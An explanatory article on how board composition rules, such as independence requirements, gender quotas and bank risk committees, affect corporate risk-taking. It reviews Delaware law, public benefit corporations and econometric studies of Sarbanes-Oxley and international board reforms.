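# Does Board Composition Change How Firms Take Risks? The Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Developers

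## What a board of directors does and what a mandate changes

A board of directors is the group that holds legal authority over a company. The directors appoint the chief executive, approve the company's largest decisions and can replace managers whose judgment they no longer trust. Since the early 2000s, governments and stock exchanges have made rules about who may sit on boards. Some rules require a majority of directors without ties to management, some require a minimum share of women, and bank regulators require a committee of directors to oversee risk. Because these rules forced changes on firms that had not chosen them, economists have used them to study whether a board's make-up affects how much risk a firm takes. Their findings are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

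When a company's managers want to launch a product with uncertain dangers, the board can approve the launch, delay it until more test results come in, or dismiss the managers. The law leaves this decision almost entirely to the directors' judgment, and people with different knowledge, loyalties or attitudes to risk may judge differently. Changing who sits on the board may still make little difference, because directors meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know from the managers they oversee, so a different group might hear the same presentation and vote the same way.

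### Powers and elections

Corporate law varies from place to place, and most of the rules below come from Delaware, which *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes as a leading jurisdiction of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of one or more people either manages the corporation's business or directs those who do. Boards of large companies do little managing themselves. They choose the senior officers, set their pay, and approve budgets and acquisitions, but leave pricing, hiring and engineering to the staff. According to the legal textbook site Open Casebook, the authority to run the business belongs to the board alone, not to shareholders.

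The Delaware statute does not require a board to vote on a product launch. Directors review a launch decision only if the company's own rules require it or if they ask to, so choosing directors carefully has little effect on the decisions they never review.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors to whom the board delegates some of its authority. A Delaware board can give a committee any of its powers except changing the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and acting on most matters that by statute require a shareholder vote. A board could therefore let a safety committee block a launch or only comment on it, so the committee's name alone doesn't show how much power it has.

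Shareholders elect the directors, normally every year, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director with or without cause. A company's charter can weaken that power by dividing the board into three classes and putting only one up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and an investor who wins every vote still needs two annual elections to replace most of the board. The charter can also let one class of shares elect certain directors, or give some directors more votes than others. So the people who supply most of a company's money may not choose its board.

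Most shareholders vote on candidates whom the sitting directors have already picked, often with the chief executive's encouragement. Researchers call a director co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Such a director may have no business or family tie to the firm and still owe the seat to the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to watch.

### What directors owe, and to whom

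According to *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own account of its corporate law, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means becoming informed. If directors meet both duties, courts defer to their decision under the business judgment rule. A director who studies a product's safety tests and has no personal stake in the outcome therefore faces little legal risk in voting to launch it, even if it later fails, or in voting to wait.

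Directors do not owe these duties to the public. In a conventional Delaware company, they may consider other groups' interests only as far as doing so benefits shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). They can delay a dangerous product because an accident would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but on this account, harm to strangers that would never cost the company anything is not a sufficient reason.

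A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. According to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's commentary, nearly two dozen such companies now trade on public markets or plan to, and the form is common among AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

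Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and directors owe outsiders no duty on account of it. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision about the balance is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

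The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). A public benefit corporation that needed capital had sold convertible debt to two existing investors. Converting it into shares would raise their holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, alleging mainly that it had not tested the market for better terms. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests, and it dismissed the claims.

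A public benefit board may hold back a dangerous product to protect outsiders, or weigh the same interests and release it. The law protects both choices, so the decision depends heavily on who the directors are.

### Monitors, advisers and the meaning of independence

Directors advise managers and monitor them. As advisers, they help managers make good decisions. For example, a director who knows the technology might suggest releasing the product to a few customers first. As monitors, they check on managers, question them and, if necessary, replace them. A monitor might ask for test results missing from a presentation, or hire an outside expert to repeat the tests.

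The two jobs call for different people. Inside directors, who usually include the chief executive, also work for the company. They know it well but are badly placed to challenge a boss. Outside directors have no job there. Donald Bowen, a finance scholar, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* that independent directors may watch managers more closely but typically know less about the firm and need time to learn. That makes it harder for them to evaluate risky and intangible investments such as research.

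Not every outside director is independent. The company's lawyer and the chief executive's sister may both sit on the board without being employees. The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, treats a director as independent only if the board itself determines that the director has no material relationship with the company. Certain ties rule a director out automatically:

- The director has worked for the company within the last three years, or a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time.
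- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period within the last three years, apart from board fees and certain deferred pay.
- The director works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three financial years.

Similar bars cover recent ties to the company's auditor and executives who sit on the committees that set each other's pay.

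This definition concerns independence from management, so even a very large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, and an investor who badly wants an early launch can count as independent. Friendship with the chief executive does not automatically disqualify a director either; the board decides whether it matters. The definition also does not cover expertise or concern for the public. Bowen adds that when the exchanges introduced their definitions, some companies could reclassify sitting directors as independent even though those directors' social and economic ties to the chief executive had hardly changed.

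### Three kinds of mandate

A board mandate is a law or listing rule that requires a certain kind of director, a certain share of directors or a certain committee.

The best-known rules on board composition in the United States concern independence. The requirement that most directors be independent came from the NYSE and Nasdaq, whose new listing rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2003) approved on November 4, 2003, although accounts often credit the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The NYSE says the requirement is meant to improve board oversight and reduce damaging conflicts of interest. It also requires companies to fill three committees entirely with independent directors: one nominates new directors, another sets the chief executive's pay and the third oversees the company's accounts and auditors.

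The NYSE treats a company as controlled if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company can choose not to have a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but it must still have an audit committee. The exemption makes some sense where the controlling owner is separate from management and can dismiss a bad chief executive without the board's help. Where the controlling owner is the chief executive, the person whom the board should monitor also chooses its members. A founder who runs a company and holds 40 percent of its votes can count as a controlling stockholder under the Delaware Code, which in some circumstances requires only a third, but the company would not qualify for the NYSE exemption. The exchange's rules do not apply to companies that have not listed their shares, and a newly listed company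 has a year to assemble its independent majority.

Gender quotas require a minimum share of women, or of each sex, on the board. Legislators adopted them chiefly to open boardrooms to women, whom companies had seldom appointed, so any effect on risk is largely a by-product. Unlike a binding quota, some rules let companies fall short if they explain why. Nasdaq tried this milder approach to raise the representation of women and minorities, according to Cadwalader's *Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules Overturned by US Court of Appeals*. Its rules would have required listed companies to have at least two "diverse" directors or explain why they did not. A federal appeals court threw out the SEC's approval of the rules by nine votes to eight on December 11, 2024, as the law firm Cahill reports in *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC's Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025).

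Risk committee requirements apply mostly to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, US lawmakers and regulators wanted a specific group of directors to oversee the risks facing a bank as a whole. An earlier version of the Federal Reserve's rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*, applied to listed banking groups with $10 billion or more in assets. The threshold is now $50 billion.

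The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires a risk committee that meets at least quarterly and whose only function is to approve and review the group's risk policies. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms, and the chair must be independent. The bank must also appoint a chief risk officer, who reports to both the committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the committee gives directors a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive, which addresses a weakness of ordinary boards.

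All these mandates change who serves on the board or how directors divide their work, but not the shareholders' votes or the directors' legal duties. Apart from the bank rule, they also do little to change what managers tell the board. The mandates affect some firms more than others. A company that already had a majority of independent directors in 2003 did not need to replace anyone, while one that did not might have had to find several new directors. Economists study the mandates' effects with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how these two groups changed.

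### Too cautious or too bold

In theory, a stronger board could make a company take either more risk or less, as Pornsit Jiraporn and Sang Mook Lee explain in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*. Managers have their careers invested in one firm and may lose their jobs if it fails, so they have reason to avoid risks that shareholders would welcome. But most executives' pay also depends on performance, and the prospect of higher pay can tempt them to take risks that shareholders would refuse. The board's task is to correct both excessive caution and excessive risk-taking.

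Suppose a company is worth $100 million and a new product has an even chance of raising its value to $140 million or cutting it to $70 million, for an average of $105 million. Shareholders who spread their money over many companies should want the launch, since larger gains on some ventures will offset their losses on others. A chief executive who expects to be fired if the product fails may prefer to drop it. In this case, a board that monitors well on the shareholders' behalf will push for the launch and so increase the company's risk.

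If failure would instead leave the company worth $50 million, the average falls to $95 million and shareholders should want to stop. But suppose the chief executive holds stock options, which give the right to buy 1 percent of the company's shares at their current price. The options will be worth $400,000 if the launch succeeds and nothing if it fails, however large the loss, so the launch is worth $200,000 to the chief executive on average. The chief executive will want to go ahead unless the fear of dismissal outweighs that sum. In this case, the same vigilant board will reduce risk by refusing.

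The effect of a stronger board on risk therefore depends on how much risk the firm was already taking. If a mandate strengthens monitoring at both timid and reckless firms, the average change in risk could be close to zero even though many boards have changed their firms' behavior.

Both calculations count only the shareholders' money. Suppose the first product's failure would also do $20 million of damage to people outside the company, and the company would never pay for it. Economists call such losses external harm. The launch would cost outsiders $10 million on average, but a board that serves its shareholders perfectly would approve it because it would still earn them an average of $5 million.

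## Measuring risk-taking and isolating the effect of a board

To learn whether a board changed a firm's risk-taking, a researcher must measure the risk the firm took and estimate what it would have been under a different board. Most studies measure risk using share prices, which reflect only some kinds of danger. The estimate is difficult because firms normally choose their own directors, so firms with different boards usually differ in many other ways.

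### What volatility captures

The most common measure of risk-taking is volatility, the spread of a firm's stock returns over a period. In *Women on board*, Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff (2016) calculate it in the usual way, by multiplying the standard deviation of a year's daily returns by the square root of 250, roughly the number of trading days in a year. The average volatility in their sample of 1,960 US firms outside finance and utilities is 45 percent.

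Some of this movement has little to do with the firm itself, since a recession or a rise in interest rates moves nearly all shares. Researchers separate the two parts with an equation called the market model:

rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢrₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is firm i's return on day t, rₘₜ is the return on the whole stock market that day, and αᵢ is a constant. Beta (βᵢ) is the firm's sensitivity to the market. If beta is 1.5, the shares tend to rise or fall by 1.5 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. The remainder, εᵢₜ, is the part of the return that the market does not explain, and its standard deviation is the firm's idiosyncratic risk. The two parts combine as squares:

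(total volatility)² = (beta × market volatility)² + (idiosyncratic risk)²

If the market's volatility is 20 percent, a firm with a beta of 1.5 has market-wide risk of 30 percent. If its idiosyncratic risk is 40 percent, its total volatility is 50 percent, because 30² + 40² = 50².

Idiosyncratic risk usually reflects a board's decisions more closely than market-wide risk does, since it includes failed products, lawsuits and factory fires. Shareholders who own many companies can mostly ignore it, but it still affects the firm's employees and neighbors.

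Volatility can also change without any change in the underlying business. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of assets and owes $50 million. A 10 percent fall in the value of the assets reduces the shareholders' stake by 20 percent. If the firm repays its debt, the same percentage fall reduces their stake by only 10 percent. A board could therefore approve a more dangerous product and keep volatility unchanged by paying off some loans.

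Two firms with equal volatility can have very different chances of causing a disaster. Suppose a video game publisher's shareholders have an even chance each year of gaining or losing 30 percent, while a chemical company's shareholders have a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 percent and a 10 percent chance of losing 90 percent because a plant explodes. Both investments have an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 30 percent, but only the chemical company endangers a town. A researcher looking at past returns might even think the chemical company is safer, because there is about a 35 percent chance that it goes ten years without an explosion and returns a steady 10 percent every year.

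Share prices also stop reflecting damage once the shares are worthless. An explosion that bankrupts the company costs its shareholders the same amount whether it does $200 million or $20 billion of harm. In the earlier launch example, the $20 million loss to outsiders would not lower the share price, because the company would never pay it.

### Other measures of risk

Researchers also look at what firms do with their money and at how likely they are to fail.

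| Measure | Why it indicates risk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Interest falls due in bad years too, so losses threaten the firm sooner | Dangers in the business itself; a firm with hazardous products may borrow little |
| Research spending | The payoff is highly uncertain | What the money buys, which may include safety testing |
| Acquisitions | They are large bets that a firm cannot easily reverse | Whether the purchase spreads the firm's risks over more businesses |
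| Default risk, the chance that a firm cannot pay its debts | It concentrates on very bad outcomes | Harm done by a firm rich enough to survive it |
| Contribution to systemic risk, the losses that one bank's distress adds across the financial system | It includes some harm to other firms | Harm outside finance, and crises unlike those in the data |
| External harm | It includes the people whom share prices leave out | Disasters that have not happened yet, since researchers must usually count past accidents, injuries or pollution |

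These measures can move in opposite directions. If a drug company borrowed less and spent more on research in the same year, it would look more cautious in a study of debt and bolder in a study of research spending. A finding that some kind of director "reduces risk" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure fell.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

In Sila and colleagues' data from 1996 to 2010, average volatility was 52 percent for firms with no women on the board, 43 percent for firms with one woman and 39 percent for firms with two. But the firms with two women were typically more than four times as large as those with none, and their average age was 33 years rather than 20. Large, old firms tend to have steadier share prices whoever sits on their boards, so these figures alone don't show that women directors make firms more cautious.

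The usual remedy is a regression that adjusts for size, age, profits, debt and other recorded differences. After those adjustments, firms whose boards had 10 percentage points more women, or about one more woman on a typical board of nine, still had roughly 1.2 percent lower volatility. The coefficient was −0.123 with a standard error of 0.052, which indicates how far the estimate might stray by chance. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, as this one is.

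A regression can adjust only for recorded factors. Sila and colleagues give the example of a firm's attitude to social responsibility. A firm that treats its customers and workers well may face fewer boycotts and lawsuits, which would steady its share price. It may also be keener to appoint women, and more women may want to join its board. The firm would then have more women directors and lower risk, even if the directors had no effect on risk.

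A firm's risk may also affect who joins its board. Women might prefer to join safer firms, or risky firms might prefer directors who resemble the existing ones. Among the 7,101 cases in which a firm appointed at least one director during a year, a doubling of volatility was associated with a 4.5 percent lower probability of appointing a woman. Sila and colleagues consider this effect too small to explain the correlation by itself.

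They then used firm fixed effects, which compare each firm with itself over time and so remove the effect of any constant trait, such as a lasting corporate culture. More than half the firms changed their share of women on the board at least once, so there was plenty of variation to study. The coefficient moved from −0.123 to 0.032, with a standard error of 0.065, so the negative correlation had come from lasting differences between firms.

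Fixed effects do not rule out reverse causation, because last year's risk can affect both this year's appointments and this year's risk. For their main result, Sila and colleagues therefore used a dynamic panel model, in which a firm's current risk depends partly on its risk in the previous two years. The model uses older values of the board and firm variables to predict the current ones, assuming that those older values are unrelated to this year's unexpected changes in risk. The coefficient for total volatility was 0.075 with a standard error of 0.157, so they again found no significant effect, and they found none on market-wide or idiosyncratic risk either.

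That standard error is large, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.38. For a quota that raised the share of women by 30 percentage points, that range includes anything from a 7 percent fall in volatility to a 12 percent rise within the year. The study gives good reason to distrust the original correlation, but it does not show that the true effect is zero.

The dynamic panel model is also not a quasi-experiment, since no law or other outside event forced these firms to change their boards. Sila and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on the strong assumption that it includes every influence that changes over time and affects both risk and the share of women on the board, except those that work through past risk. A firm that adopts a safer strategy and recruits women to its board in the same year could violate this assumption.

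As a check, the study compared 153 firms that had replaced a departing man over 60 with a woman against similar firms that had replaced such a man with another man. The comparison was limited to men over 60 because they were more likely to have retired than to have been forced out by shareholders. Risk changed by about the same amount in both groups. The study also found no significant link between the share of women on the board and research spending, debt or the variability of profits. Weak evidence suggested that firms with more women had slightly more diversified revenue.

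### Comparing changes instead of levels

A board mandate helps because it changes some boards whether or not the firms wanted a change. Suppose a new rule requires most directors to be independent. Volatility falls from 40 to 34 percent in the firms that must replace directors, and from 38 to 36 percent in the firms that already comply. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the affected firms minus the change in the others:

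(34 − 40) − (36 − 38) = −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points

The 2-point fall in the unaffected firms is an estimate of the effect of everything else that happened over the period, such as a calmer economy. Lasting differences between the two groups cancel out because the calculation uses only changes.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the rule, volatility in the affected firms would also have fallen by 2 points, to 38 percent. No one can observe that outcome. If the affected firms were young and becoming steadier as they grew, their volatility might have fallen by 5 points anyway, and the rule would have lowered it by only 1 more point.

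The assumption can also fail because the groups start at different levels. Suppose a calmer market cuts every firm's volatility by a quarter. Volatility falls by 15 points at a firm that started at 60 percent, but by 7.5 points at a firm that started at 30 percent. If a new rule affects only the more volatile firms, its estimated effect will include a 7.5-point reduction that it did not cause. Analyzing percentage changes would fix this case, but would fail if the market lowered every firm's volatility by the same number of points.

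Other events can affect the two groups differently. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, brought new accounting requirements at about the same time as the exchanges' independence rules, and firms with few independent directors may have found those requirements harder to meet. Firms may also change their boards before a rule takes effect, or avoid it by changing their legal form, as some did after Norway imposed its gender quota. Even without these problems, the estimate describes the firms that had to change and may not hold for firms that had already chosen independent boards.

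Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. Similar trends make the parallel-trends assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because the groups might have diverged later for reasons unrelated to the rule. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025), the assumption is untestable when a rule takes effect for all affected firms at once, and only partly testable when it takes effect in stages.

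*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes projecting the earlier pattern forward when the groups were already converging. In the example, affected firms were 2 points more volatile than the others just before the rule. Suppose the gap had been 4 points two years earlier and 3 points one year earlier. At that pace, the gap would have shrunk to 1 point after the rule. It actually went to −2, so the estimated effect is −3 points instead of −4. This estimate assumes that the gap would have kept shrinking at the same pace without the rule, which is also impossible to observe.

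### Cutoffs and outside influences

Regression discontinuity uses a rule that starts at a cutoff. For example, a researcher could compare banking groups just above the Federal Reserve's $50 billion threshold for risk committees with groups just below it. The two sets should be alike in most respects apart from the requirement. The comparison fails if banks deliberately stay below the threshold or if another regulation starts at the same size. It also provides little evidence about much larger banks, and there may be too few banks near the threshold for a precise estimate.

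An instrumental variable is an outside influence that affects a firm's risk only by changing its board. Researchers have often used the share of a firm's male directors who sit with women on other boards. These men may know more women to recommend, and their acquaintances should not otherwise affect the firm's volatility.

Sila and colleagues tried this instrument and found it unreliable. In one version, women directors appeared to reduce risk significantly. The result lost significance when they adjusted for the outside board seats of all directors instead of only the men, even though the two counts were almost perfectly correlated. With a closely related instrument, women directors appeared to increase total volatility, though the evidence was weaker. A formal test then rejected the assumption that both instruments were valid. A director with many outside contacts may affect a firm's risk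 in ways unrelated to recruiting women.

### When rules arrive at different times

Many studies combine reforms that different countries or states adopted in different years. This once seemed safer than studying a single reform, because one unusual year could not drive the whole result. In *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) counted 407 papers with such staggered designs in leading finance and accounting journals from 2000 to 2019.

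The usual regression can mislead here because it can use firms that have already gone through a reform as the comparison group for firms that reform later. Suppose country A reforms its boards in 2000 and country B in 2005. In A, the reform lowers volatility by 1 point a year for ten years. In B, it lowers volatility by 3 points by 2010. From 2005 to 2010, volatility falls by 3 points in B and 5 points in A, so the comparison gives −3 − (−5) = +2. This result would imply that the reform raised risk in B, even though it reduced risk in both countries.

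The regression averages these flawed comparisons with sound ones, and the flawed ones can outweigh the rest. Baker and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data based on the accounts of US companies. In one simulation, the imaginary reform raised profitability in every group of firms, but the standard estimate was, on average, negative and statistically significant. In another, the reform helped some firms and hurt others, with no effect on average, but the standard method still produced a statistically significant estimate in 79 percent of 500 trials.

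The flaw can change conclusions about real firms too. In *How Much Do We Trust Staggered Difference-in-Differences Estimates?*, Larcker, Wang and Baker re-examined a finding that firms cut capital spending and research after their countries legalized share buybacks. The estimated cuts disappeared when the comparison group excluded firms that were already free to buy back shares.

This bias does not arise when a rule reaches all affected firms at the same time, or when its effect is the same for every firm and constant over time. Otherwise, researchers can limit the comparison group to firms that have not yet reformed. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method estimates the effect separately for each wave of reform and each year, then averages the results. Another method, stacked regression, builds a separate dataset for each wave, with a comparison group of unreformed firms, and analyzes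 the datasets together.

### The dispute over board reforms in 41 countries

In *Board reforms and firm value*, Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017) studied reforms that countries adopted between 1990 and 2012. The reforms required or recommended independent boards, audit committees or auditors, or separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The study measured firm value with Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the book value of its assets. Q rose after the reforms, and the gains came from independent boards and audit committees, not from separating the two jobs.

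Baker and colleagues obtained the data and reproduced the result. They then applied the two corrected methods, without adjusting for firm and country characteristics. They did this for each country's major reform, as the original study defined it, and for its first reform. The table gives the estimated rise in Q, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | Major reforms | First reforms |
|---|---|---|
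| Standard regression | 0.110 (0.05) | 0.136 (0.07) |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.062 (0.135) | 0.116 (0.094) |
| Stacked regression | 0.063 (0.051) | 0.166 (0.055) |

A rise of 0.110 in Q means about 11 cents of extra market value for each dollar of assets. Under both corrected methods, the estimate for major reforms fell by more than 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for first reforms is mixed, since stacked regression gave a larger and clearly significant increase. But Q in the reforming countries was unusually low three years before the first reform and had been rising since then. Countries may have reformed their boards after a bad period for share prices, in which case some of the later gain could be an ordinary recovery.

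The original researchers had already replied to an earlier draft of the critique in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Li and colleagues, 2021). They accused their critics of selectively changing the data and methods without properly disclosing the changes. They argued that these changes, more than the corrected methods, had weakened the tests and made the results insignificant. The increase in value remained significant in their own corrected tests. Baker and colleagues responded in a footnote to the published paper that the reply had added three countries that never reformed (Ivory Coast, Venezuela and Vietnam). They did not examine the new tests, and said they had aimed to test the original finding on the original data.

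The complaint about weak tests is partly justified. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate for major reforms has a standard error of 0.135, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.20 to a rise of about 0.33, which includes the original estimate of 0.110. Baker and colleagues therefore showed that the evidence for a gain was fragile, but not that the reforms had failed. The added countries create another problem, because the analysis must assume that firms in Venezuela or Vietnam show how firms in the other 41 countries would have fared without reform, which is hard to believe for economies so different from most of the others.

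Even a reliable result would be about firm value, not risk. As in the launch examples, a vigilant board can raise a firm's value by having it take more risk or less, so a rise in Q does not show whether risk rose or fell.

Researchers have used the same reforms to study many other outcomes. *Board governance and investment sensitivity to stock price* uses them to study how firms invest, and *Corporate governance and labor investment efficiency* cites a 2020 study by Hu and colleagues that linked the reforms to a lower risk of sudden crashes in share prices. The crash finding is closer to the question of risk-taking. Testing many outcomes against one set of reforms also makes false positives more likely. If a reform had no effect, tests of 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent threshold would still have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result, whether one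 researcher ran all the tests or 20 researchers ran one each.

*Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem in research on US state laws that restrict corporate takeovers. Earlier studies had reported significant effects on 73 of 114 outcomes, but only 28 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that a new estimate should be at least 2.5 times its standard error, instead of the usual 2 or so, if researchers have already reported five findings from the same event, and at least 3 times if they have reported 20.

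## Do independent directors make firms more cautious?

After the United States tightened its governance rules in 2002 and 2003, share prices became steadier at US firms relative to similar foreign ones, and the change was larger at firms that had lacked a majority of outside directors. Independent directors may have made these firms more cautious, but the same reforms exposed managers to new penalties and required costly checks on their accounting, and either could also have discouraged risk-taking.

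### What the reforms required

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002, directly changed the make-up of boards in only one way, by requiring an audit committee of independent directors (Kay and Vojtech 2015, *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*). The stock exchanges required the independent majority and the other two committees.

The SEC's approval order, printed in the Federal Register (2003), gave NYSE companies until their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or until October 31, 2004, whichever came first, to comply with its independence rules. A company that elected only part of its board each year could keep a director who did not qualify as independent for one more annual meeting, but not beyond 2005. Directors who were not managers also had to meet regularly without managers present. The NYSE required audit committees to discuss the company's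 policies on assessing and managing risk. The exchanges' independence standards still apply, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Director independence* (2025).

Most large companies already had the required majority of independent directors. *Board independence and the variability of firm performance* (Bird, Huang and Lu, 2018) studied 983 companies from the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, excluding banks and utilities. In 2001, 253 of them lacked an independent majority. Independent directors held an average of 43 percent of board seats at those firms before they complied, compared with 69 percent at the other 730.

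Some boards changed well before the 2004 deadline, because the NYSE had filed its proposal in August 2002 and many firms had been adding independent directors for years without any rule. A few changed after the deadline.

The Act also made changes unrelated to who sat on the board. Auditors had to review each company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Managers faced heavier penalties for misleading statements and could lose bonuses and profits on their shares if the company later had to correct its accounts.

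### Steadier share prices and profits

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared US companies with British and Canadian companies not listed in the United States, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US companies cut their combined spending on research, buildings and equipment relative to the foreign companies. They also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. The results were similar when the study compared only firms of similar size in the same industry, so differences in industry mix probably do not explain them.

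Something else that affected only the United States could still have caused the decline. Bargeron and colleagues acknowledge this, though they knew of no such cause. In a published response, *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, Dey (2010) praised the analysis as careful but warned that evidence of this kind "needs to be interpreted with caution".

Comparing US firms with one another gives better evidence about the effect of directors. After the Act, volatility fell more and cash holdings rose more at firms that had previously lacked a majority of outside directors than at other US firms. But the cut in investment did not differ significantly between the two groups. If new directors had been the main reason for the cut, the firms whose boards changed most should have cut investment most.

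*How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk-Taking?* (Jiraporn and Lee, 2018) reports the largest effect. It uses difference-in-differences to estimate that board independence reduced total volatility by 24.87 percent and idiosyncratic risk by 12.60 percent.

Together, those two numbers imply a surprisingly large fall in market-wide risk. The firm in the earlier example had market-wide risk of 30 percent, idiosyncratic risk of 40 percent and total volatility of 50 percent. If its total volatility fell by 24.87 percent and its idiosyncratic risk by 12.60 percent, its market-wide risk would have to fall from 30 percent to about 14 percent. Yet a board that rejects a dangerous product should mostly reduce idiosyncratic risk.

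Debt repayment, which can reduce a firm's market-wide risk, is an unlikely explanation here. Kay and Vojtech compared firms that had to make at least two of the four required changes with firms that had to make fewer. The more affected firms increased their debt ratios by about 1 percentage point relative to the others, or 7 percent of their earlier average. Firms without independent boards may instead have been more exposed to the technology crash of 2000 to 2002 and then recovered from it. In that case, the difference-in-differences estimate of the new directors' effect would include that recovery.

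Bird and colleagues also calculated how much each firm's return on assets, its annual profit divided by its assets, varied from year to year. Before the reforms, the standard deviation averaged 4.8 percentage points in both groups. Afterwards it was 2.8 points at the firms that had to add independent directors and 3.5 points at the others, so the simple difference-in-differences estimate is −0.7 points. Monthly share returns and Tobin's Q also became significantly less variable at the affected firms.

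On average, the affected firms' research spending, equipment spending and cash holdings did not change significantly relative to other firms, but all three varied less from year to year. Bird and colleagues argue that independent directors restrain powerful chief executives, who tend to make extreme decisions. If a chief executive needs more approvals and must document more of the reasoning, the firm will have fewer very large successes as well as fewer disasters.

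Part of this result may come from how the study divided the years. The later period ran from 2002 to 2006 for firms that already complied, but for the affected firms it began only when each firm complied. A firm that complied in 2004 therefore had a later period of just three years, which left out the turbulent stock market of 2002. A standard deviation calculated from three years of independent, normally distributed figures is also about 6 percent lower on average than one calculated from five, even if the underlying volatility is the same.

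That arithmetic alone cannot account for the 20 percent gap between 2.8 and 3.5 points. Bird and colleagues also tested each year's deviation from its predicted value, which avoids the problem of short periods, and again found a significant reduction. But in that test they still counted 2002 and 2003 in the later period for one group and, in many cases, in the earlier period for the other.

### Separating the directors from the rest of the law

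Law professor Kate Litvak's *Defensive Management* (2014) studies foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, some of which faced the Act but not the whole set of board rules. Companies listed on a major US exchange must obey the Act, but those whose US shares trade only over the counter, or only among large institutions, are exempt. Litvak paired each company with a similar one from its home country that had no US-traded shares. In 340 pairs one company was subject to the Act, and in 591 neither was.

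Her method takes three differences. Suppose volatility falls from 40 to 32 percent at a German company listed in New York, and from 38 to 35 percent at its German match, a difference of 5 points. If the same calculation for companies traded over the counter gives 1 point, the estimated effect of the Act is a fall of 4 points. This removes changes in the home country and the effects of trading in the United States, as long as those effects were the same for both kinds of company.

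Litvak compared 2001 with the average of 2003 to 2005. Total, market-wide and idiosyncratic volatility all fell significantly more in the pairs subject to the Act. When she tested each set of pairs separately, daily idiosyncratic volatility at companies subject to the Act fell by 0.3 percentage points relative to their matches, or about 5 points on an annual scale. That figure is the baseline of a regression, so it is only a rough guide to the average company. Total volatility at these companies did not fall significantly in this test. The exempt companies showed no significant fall on any of the three measures.

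New independent directors are unlikely to explain this result, because the NYSE let foreign companies follow their home country's practice instead of its majority rule. They did need an independent audit committee, but not until July 31, 2005, according to the Federal Register. Litvak found similar results when she ended the later period in 2004, before that deadline. Some companies may have changed their boards early, but most of the decline probably came from another part of the Act or from an unrelated difference between the two kinds of company.

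Litvak's explanation is "defensive management", or excessive caution to avoid lawsuits and investigations. Managers might hold redundant meetings, pay for outside opinions they do not need, or avoid an unusual business model because it would be hard to audit. Fast-growing companies subject to the Act increased their liquid assets the most, perhaps because their controls were weaker and auditors worried about them more.

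Managers' pay may also have played a part. *How did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affect managerial incentives* (Hillier and colleagues, 2021) finds that, before the Act, share-based pay was associated with larger increases in risk around corporate acquisitions. The link weakened after the Act, and the paper attributes the fall in acquisition risk to this change in how managers responded to their pay.

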